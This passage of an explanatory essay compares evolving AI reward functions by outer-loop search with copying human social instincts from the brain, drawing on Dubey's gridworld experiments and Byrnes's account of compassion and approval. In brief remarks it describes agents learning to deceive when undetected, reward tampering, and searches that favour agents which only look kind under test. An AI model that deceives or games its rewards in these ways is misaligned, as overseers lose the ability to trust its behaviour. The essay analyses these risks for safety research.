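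The agents lived in grids with food, poison and places that were hard to leave. They gained 1 point for each step on the food square and lost 1 for each step on poison. Dubey and colleagues scored each reward function by the average number of task points over 100 worlds. The best results with some of the combinations were:

| World | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
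|---|---|---|---|---|
| small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| small grid, agent moved elsewhere after reaching food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| large grid, agent moved elsewhere after reaching food | low | low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps by making the agent explore, as the small penalty for hunger did in Singh and colleagues' world of boxes. With an aspiration of 0.95, every step on an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried. Without the comparison, all empty squares look equally good, and the agent wanders at random until it finds food.

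Both tendencies also help when food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a food square settles at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for an agent that learns from the task reward alone. For an agent that compares each reward with an aspiration of 0.95, it settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. When the food disappears, the first agent takes much longer to give up on the square because its estimate is higher.

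High aspirations can also do harm. In the large grid, some agents that used comparison without habituation came to avoid food, because reaching it sent them back to places they had learned to value very little after repeated disappointment. Habituation prevented this by also lowering what the agents expected from those places, so empty squares disappointed them less.

In a separate test, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with nearly equal payoffs. Comparison lowered their reward without improving their choices. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the agents that did best kept raising their aspiration. They gained more points than the others but became less and less satisfied, if reward measures satisfaction. Dubey and colleagues assume this to connect their results with happiness, but acknowledge that it blurs the difference between wanting something and liking it.

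The match is still only partial, because people often compare themselves with their neighbours, while these agents lived alone and received their aspiration level from the experimenters. If the aspiration level were a partner's payoff, the partner's gains would lower the agent's reward even when the agent was ahead, which would make the agent competitive instead of inequity-averse.

### Whether a resemblance shows a common cause

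Dubey and colleagues designed the comparison and habituation terms to represent the human tendencies they wanted to explain, so the search result alone does not show that people compare and habituate for the same reasons as these agents. Of the 1,330 combinations of weights, 1,210 give some weight to comparison, so a winner picked at random would include it 91 per cent of the time. Its presence in the winner is therefore almost no evidence on its own that comparison helps the agents, and the difference in points between agents with and without it is better evidence. The weights also could not be negative, so the search could not have found a preference for falling short of the aspiration.

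The same problem affects other searches. Singh and colleagues supplied the recency term that made a forager look curious, and a language model may generate a guilt term because guilt appears in its training text. The search space can also exclude a drive. Wang and colleagues' two-unit networks could not represent the full Fehr–Schmidt formula, so its absence from the results isn't evidence that selection disfavours it.

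The inference also assumes that the simulated worlds resemble those in which human ancestors evolved. For agents that only compared rewards with an aspiration level, the best level was 0.9 when they could stay at the food, 0.05 when they were moved elsewhere afterwards, and 0.001 in the large grid. Lowering the aspiration level during life helped in some worlds, while raising it helped in others. A search can therefore produce a contented agent or a restless one, depending on the world. Wang and colleagues also got different weights in the games Cleanup and Harvest. Without evidence about ancestral conditions, an experimenter could pick the world that gives the most human-looking result.

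Another assumption is that other reward functions would not have done as well. In the world where agents could stay at the food, the best reward that combined the task with comparison was

0.4r + 0.4(r − 0.9) = 0.8(r − 0.45)

This is equivalent to pure comparison with an aspiration of 0.45, because multiplying the reward by 0.8 doesn't change what these agents do. It earned 2,095 points, compared with 2,097 for an aspiration of 0.9. The search therefore did not identify a single best aspiration level, and the weight on the task reward had no separate meaning.

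Singh and colleagues counted their small penalty for hunger as part of the fitness-based reward. By their standard, much of the gain from comparison would disappear, since the baseline would already include it. Dubey and colleagues did test one alternative, starting the agent with optimistic estimates, and report that comparison cannot be reduced to it.

Habituation has an exact substitute too. Write R for the part of the reward that doesn't include Q(s, a), α for the learning rate, γ for the discount factor and Q′ for the best value available in the next state. The agent's update is then

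Q ← Q + α[R + γQ′ − (1 + w₂)Q]

which is the same as

Q ← Q + α(1 + w₂)[R/(1 + w₂) + γQ′/(1 + w₂) − Q]

This is ordinary Q-learning with a higher learning rate, a smaller reward and a lower discount factor. In the world where food moved, the winning reward had w₂ = 0.1, so the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.99/1.1 = 0.9. An agent that never habituates but cares less about the future would behave identically at every step. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99 throughout, so their search could not have found a lower one instead.

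Even if one reward outperformed all the others, that wouldn't establish why people evolved a similar one, because selection can favour the same reward for different reasons. Dubey and colleagues describe an economic model in which habituation evolves because an agent can't tell similar levels of satisfaction apart and can feel only a limited range of them. Resetting expectations then keeps small differences noticeable. The agents in Dubey and colleagues' own simulations have no such limits, and habituation helps them learn. People might habituate for either reason or both.

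Finally, experimenters should decide what a reward means before seeing it. Dubey and colleagues defined their terms before the search, although "aspiration" is only one possible name for a constant that makes empty squares unpleasant, and "hunger" or "boredom" would fit as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they interpreted their weights after training. With other results, they might have told a different but equally plausible story about the same game.

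An experimenter could guard against this by choosing a human experiment in advance and running it on the evolved agents. For example, the agents could play the ultimatum game with and without a fairer offer available to the proposer. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same rate of refusal in both cases, but people refuse far more often when the proposer could have been fairer. If the agents reproduced that difference and the search space had no term for blame, this would be a much stronger match with people than cooperation in Cleanup.

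### How a weak match narrows the possibilities

A weak match can still rule out some explanations. Dubey and colleagues' agents show that constant dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, at least when food is hard to find or keeps moving, so we can't dismiss it as a malfunction that could never have helped anyone. Their results also suggest that if human aspirations exist to encourage exploration, they should matter less when all the options are nearly equal, and people should adjust them when conditions change.

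Cooperation did not evolve in the Cleanup game when partners were random and each agent had its own reward network, so social dilemmas alone are not enough to explain human generosity. An explanation also needs something like kinship, lasting groups, or partners who can recognise and reward a generous person.

None of this settles whether the human drives are innate. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people could learn their aspirations from peers or adopt them from their parents or culture. Their simulations would work equally well in each case, because the agents only need to have an aspiration.

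## Searching for social instincts or copying them from the brain

The searches so far have produced a general concern for others and little else like a human social drive. To give an agent compassion or a wish to be liked, researchers could run larger searches in richer simulated worlds, or they could work out how the human brain generates these drives and write that mechanism into the agent's reward function. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has argued for the second approach since 2022.

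Byrnes expects that AI that can do whatever people can will learn continually from reward, roughly as brains do. He fears that with the wrong reward function, such AI would not care whether people live or die. An Asterisk magazine article about his work points out that his account of the brain will matter much less for AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough to produce such AI.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

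In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part is more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It starts out like an untrained neural network and acquires its knowledge during life. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which supply the brain's reward function.

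This division makes social drives hard to explain. A scientist feels ashamed after a blunder in front of an admired colleague, but "colleague" is a learned idea, and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes proposes a set of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. According to Asterisk, a baby laughs when it detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. An assessor learns which activity in the learning part tends to come before laughter. Years later, a joke can produce similar activity and set off the same innate response, although the steering part has no concept of a joke.

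Such predictions also allow a thought to produce reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a spider, which a genetically built detector can pick up when it is in view but not when it has crawled behind the sofa. If only the detector affected reward, a person would learn to close their eyes to feel better. But an assessor also responds to the belief that a spider is near, so the discomfort continues and the person keeps avoiding the sofa. In the same way, a friend's suffering can be painful even when the friend is far away.

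### The proposed circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes set out to explain how the steering part could produce such drives. He proposed that one circuit underlies compassion, spite and much of the desire for status. *Social drives 1* divides its rewards into four kinds:

| How the brain classes the other person | Other person's attention is elsewhere | Other person is thinking about the agent |
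|---|---|---|
| friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: their good opinion is pleasant and their bad opinion unpleasant |
| enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant | Provocation Reward: picking a fight is pleasant |

A simplified formula for the left-hand column, which is not Byrnes's own, would be

r = a · f · v

Here *v* is how the other person seems to feel, from very bad to very good, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is how important the person seems. Byrnes treats importance as a multiplier, but he suspects that separate groups of neurons represent friend and enemy, so changing the sign of *f* may have further effects.

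Sympathy Reward can motivate an agent to help a suffering friend, but it can also motivate the agent to avoid thinking about the friend. Suppose the friend's pain gives the agent a reward of −5 on each of ten steps, and the agent can end the pain at once through an effort that gives −8. Helping gives −8 in total, which is much better than −50. But if looking away takes no effort and stops the agent from thinking about the friend, it gives 0, which is better still. Byrnes lists other ways to escape the discomfort, such as coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or persuading oneself that they are fine. These resemble reward tampering, because the agent changes what the drive responds to and leaves the friend in pain.

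Byrnes therefore thinks the puzzle is why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. Approval Reward is part of his answer. If turning away makes the agent imagine another friend's contempt, with a penalty of 10, helping becomes the best choice again. He also mentions love, and anxiety that holds a person's attention against their will. A designer who gave an agent only sympathy might therefore find that it avoids people who are suffering.

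In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that Approval Reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and adopt the norms of those they admire. He attributes pride to imagining an admirer's reaction, which he thinks many people do thousands of times a day. The drive can also lead to flattery, lying and competition over arbitrary status symbols.

One reader objected that approval could explain why people follow norms but not how they started enforcing them. If nobody yet punishes dishonesty, punishing it would not signal honesty, so it would not win approval. Byrnes replied that anger can begin for other reasons. If one sister wants pizza and the other sushi, each makes the other's evening worse and may start to seem like an enemy. Onlookers learn that people get angry about what they care about, so anger at a liar can then impress someone who values honesty. He conceded that he hadn't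 worked out in detail how a person who gets in the way comes to count as an enemy. An engineer would need that rule because it determines when compassion turns into spite.

### Byrnes on reward design and outer-loop search

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) criticises reinforcement learning textbooks for explaining at length how to maximise reward but saying very little about what to reward. Byrnes's example is a penalty for lying. A reward function based only on behaviour can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. He expects a capable agent to learn to deceive whenever it can get away with it.

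In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he suggests that human social instincts avoid this because they respond to thoughts as well as actions. For example, a liar can feel guilty about a lie that nobody has discovered. He takes these instincts as proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. However, he says he has found only some useful ways of thinking about the problem and no finished design.

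Byrnes expects programmers, rather than an outer loop, to supply that design. In *The technical alignment problem*, he contrasts two ways to develop brain-like AI. In the first, an automated search replaces evolution and produces the whole agent. In the second, which he expects, programmers write the code that corresponds to the genome, including the reward function, and the agent learns the rest. As a warning about searches, he cites an evolutionary search for image-labeling programs. The winning program labeled the images by where they were stored on the disk.

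Searching only for the reward function falls between these two, because people still write the learning algorithm. This gives the search fewer ways to exploit flaws in the test than if it produced the whole agent. But it still selects whatever raises the score, so a reward function that only makes agents look kind during the test would score as well as one that makes them kind.

### Three reasons to search

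One advantage of searching for social instincts is that researchers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain's circuits. Wang and colleagues evolved regard for others in Cleanup without using any knowledge of the hypothalamus. However, their program gave each agent its partners' points. A household robot wouldn't have that input and would have to recognise from a face or a voice that a child was frightened. Researchers would still need a way to connect an innate reward with what the robot had learned about children, which is the problem that Thought Assessors are meant to solve.

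A search can also explore drives that no animal has. The search over curiosity programs found at least one that its designers believed was new. New drives could be useful for an agent that can copy itself, which may need restraints that no animal ever needed. But people have no experience of how a new drive goes wrong, while they know a great deal about the failures of compassion and pride. Designers can also change the instincts they copy, as Byrnes wants to do. He suggests that they might weaken jealousy and strengthen compassion, perhaps beyond the human range.

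The last argument is that evolution was a search of this kind and produced human kindness. This shows that such a search can succeed, but not how often it does. Evolution also produced many species that show no kindness to strangers, and in simulations it has produced spite and deception. Its success with humans may have depended on ancestral conditions that nobody knows how to recreate.

Another difference is that evolution selected for fitness, while the proposed search would score agents on kind behaviour. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, includes the argument that human motives contain nothing resembling fitness, even though evolution selected for it. If kindness arose because it helped ancestors leave descendants, selecting directly for kind behaviour is a different experiment and may not produce kind motives. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes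 outer loops as slow and wasteful but tied to hard facts, such as death or bankruptcy. A simulated outer loop is tied only to the score its designer wrote.

### Cost, readability and selfish pressure

Metoyer's search over four drives gives an idea of how much computation this takes. It used 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each to set twelve numbers on two small tasks. The total was about 3.1 billion steps, or 260 million per number. At an assumed 1,000 steps per second, one processor would need 36 days, which is feasible. But the search covered very little of the space. Testing every combination of just two values for each number would have required 4,096 candidates, and Metoyer tried 240.

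Searching for human social drives would take far more computation, because each candidate has to be tested over something like a childhood. Byrnes has suggested that a brain-like program might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, so that 20 years of experience would take about a week. At that speed, 1,560 lives would take 30 years on one machine. Using 1,560 machines would cut this to a week only if all the candidates could be tested at once, which an evolutionary search can't do because it uses earlier scores to choose later candidates. Each agent would also need other agents to live with, which multiplies the computation again.

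The results may also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues evolved only 14 numbers and still had to guess what some of them meant. A larger network could represent subtler drives, but its designers would find it harder to check whether it rewarded helping people or merely being near people who were doing well.

Selection also favours whatever succeeds in the simulated world, so any loophole in that world can shape the agents' drives. If agents gain by pleasing whoever controls the food, the search may produce a drive to flatter the powerful. Designers can correct some of this by changing the world or how agents are grouped, as in the Cleanup experiments.

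Developers have less control over competition outside the simulation than inside it. Byrnes expects companies or governments to come under pressure to replace generous agents with selfish, ruthlessly competitive ones. This threatens both routes, since a developer could delete a copied instinct as easily as an evolved one. But a search would make the change easier to overlook, because a company that scored its agents on profit might remove their generosity without anyone deciding to.

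### What could go wrong with a copy

Nobody has yet found the circuit that Byrnes wants to copy. In *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He expects them to work like two known groups of hypothalamic neurons that inhibit each other, one active in hunger and the other in fullness. His posts offer hypotheses, and he asks for brain maps and experiments to test them.

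Asterisk collects evidence that fits his general picture:

- In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.
- Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that take part in making isolation unpleasant and reunion attractive.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches a tutor's song, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

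The first finding supports the theory only weakly, because these regions also control breathing, temperature and many other functions that could require many kinds of cell. Dulac's result is more direct evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but loneliness in mice is very different from human compassion. The songbird finding shows that a brain can compute a reward by comparing the animal's behaviour with a memory. None of these findings explains how one person's pain becomes unpleasant to another. By the article's estimate, testing the theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

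A partial copy of human social instincts could behave worse than either the original or an agent with no social drives. Byrnes worries that a sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy, so that deleting jealousy would also delete fairness. Fehr and Schmidt's formula illustrates the risk, if we let its envy weight stand in for jealousy. An average envy weight makes a person refuse very low offers in the ultimatum game. If a designer sets that weight to zero but keeps a strong guilt weight, the agent still shares when it is ahead, but it accepts a single cent from a greedy partner. In Harvest, envy also led agents to fine those who took too many apples.

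Even a perfect copy of human social instincts would put drives that evolved for human brains into a new learner, which might find better ways to stop noticing suffering. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether greater intelligence would systematically change an agent's motives. He considers the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley both brilliant, but only Noether good. He would hesitate to extend any pattern among people to minds far outside the human range.

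The agent's upbringing would differ too. Byrnes argues that a loving family wouldn't be enough, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees that way with bad results. He thinks upbringing would matter even with the right instincts, because people from different cultures disagree about what a good life is. If training required 5,000 hours of conversation with people, the conversations would take about 30 weeks, while the rest of the 20-year childhood would take one week. Developers who skipped the conversations would be far ahead. Byrnes speculates that the agent could learn mostly from videos, with labels marking which people to admire, but doesn't claim to know that this would work.

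### Whether empathy needs its own mechanism

Both routes assume that empathy requires something special in the reward function. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that it doesn't, and Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. Millidge sees empathy as a by-product of learning, because a brain that has learned that its own pain is bad will apply the same estimate to someone else's pain, since the two situations look alike.

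Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Prediction errors could produce this change. Suppose seeing a friend hurt starts with a value of −1 because it resembles being hurt oneself. If no pain follows, the reward is 0 and the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, so the value rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value reaches about −0.12 after 20 such experiences, and the empathy has nearly disappeared. The argument depends on how well the learner can distinguish the two situations and on whether it keeps learning. An agent whose estimates stopped changing early might stay empathetic.

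*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* gives another reason an exact copy might be unnecessary. According to the theory it describes, human values come from bargains among many simple circuits that favor different things. If the innate appeal of spiders and small fluffy animals were swapped in someone from birth, that person would have odd tastes but could probably still get along with everyone else. If so, a rough copy might be good enough. But swapping two tastes is a mild test, and the theory would be harder to believe if the altered circuit were the one that makes other people's suffering unpleasant.

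### Fixing the form and searching for the numbers

A designer can combine the two routes by taking the form of a reward from neuroscience or psychology and letting an outer loop choose its parameters. Hughes and colleagues did this with an economic model of envy and guilt, and Metoyer did it with drives that rise and fall like hunger.

Byrnes's account could supply the form of a reward function for social drives. Suppose it needed six numbers: a strength for each of the four rewards, a threshold at which someone becomes an enemy, and a rate at which grudges fade. Five possible values for each would give 15,625 candidates. Setting the two rewards for harming enemies to zero would leave 625. Researchers could also test the effect of removing those two rewards by running simulated agents with and without them and comparing how the agents treat cheats. They can't do the same with people, for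 example by removing jealousy to see whether fairness survives.

Fixing the strength of sympathy at a high value would not guarantee compassion. If the simulated world favoured selfishness, the search could instead lower the threshold for treating others as enemies, leaving the agent with no friends to feel sympathy for. The designer would have to measure what the agents do and not rely on what the parameters are called.

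Some of this tuning will probably happen even if researchers mean only to copy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* observes that experts usually write rewards by trying one, seeing how the agent performs, and adjusting it. This informal outer loop can overfit, producing a reward that suits only the learner used for tuning. An engineer copying a half-understood brain circuit would have many gaps to fill this way. An automated search would at least record every candidate it rejected.

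A project called aintelope set out to test copied instincts in simulation. Three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg started it in June 2022 in response to Byrnes's proposal. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”*, reports that they had built a toy world and a simple learning agent and had collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They planned to test whether a few instincts could produce complex behaviour and shorten training, and then whether a few could make groups of agents behave helpfully. They kept the code private because of its potential impact. The announcement shows that work on this approach can begin, but it gives no experimental results to show whether the approach works.

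Their list is long enough that such a project might also benefit from an outer loop. There are 34,220 ways to choose three instincts from 60, even before setting the strength of each. Neuroscientists could narrow the choice by saying which instincts occur together in the brain, and a search could rank the combinations that remain.

### Evidence that would favour each route

The case for searching would be stronger if separate searches arrived at similar social rewards despite starting from different candidates and using different simulated worlds. Those rewards would then have to keep working with stronger learners and unfamiliar partners, and reproduce the result of a human experiment chosen in advance. It would also help if the search found a way to recognise distress without being given it as a ready-made number. The case would be weaker if each new world produced a different reward, or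 if stronger learners kept finding loopholes.

The case for copying depends first on finding the circuit. Byrnes's account predicts that some neurons in the brain's steering part respond differently to a friend's distress than to an enemy's, and that activating or silencing them should change how an animal reacts. Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. If a simulated version of the circuit then produced helpful behaviour in agents whose upbringings were very unlike a human's, copying would become much more attractive. If compassion turned out to depend on dozens of scattered circuits, or to disappear when the upbringing changed, a partial copy would be risky.

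A direct comparison would train the same kind of learner with an evolved reward, a reward copied from the brain and a mix of the two, using equal amounts of computing and tests that none of the designers had seen. It should also include an agent with no social reward. If that agent learned to care about others just as well, Millidge would be right about that kind of learner, and there would be no need to search for its social instincts or copy them from the brain.
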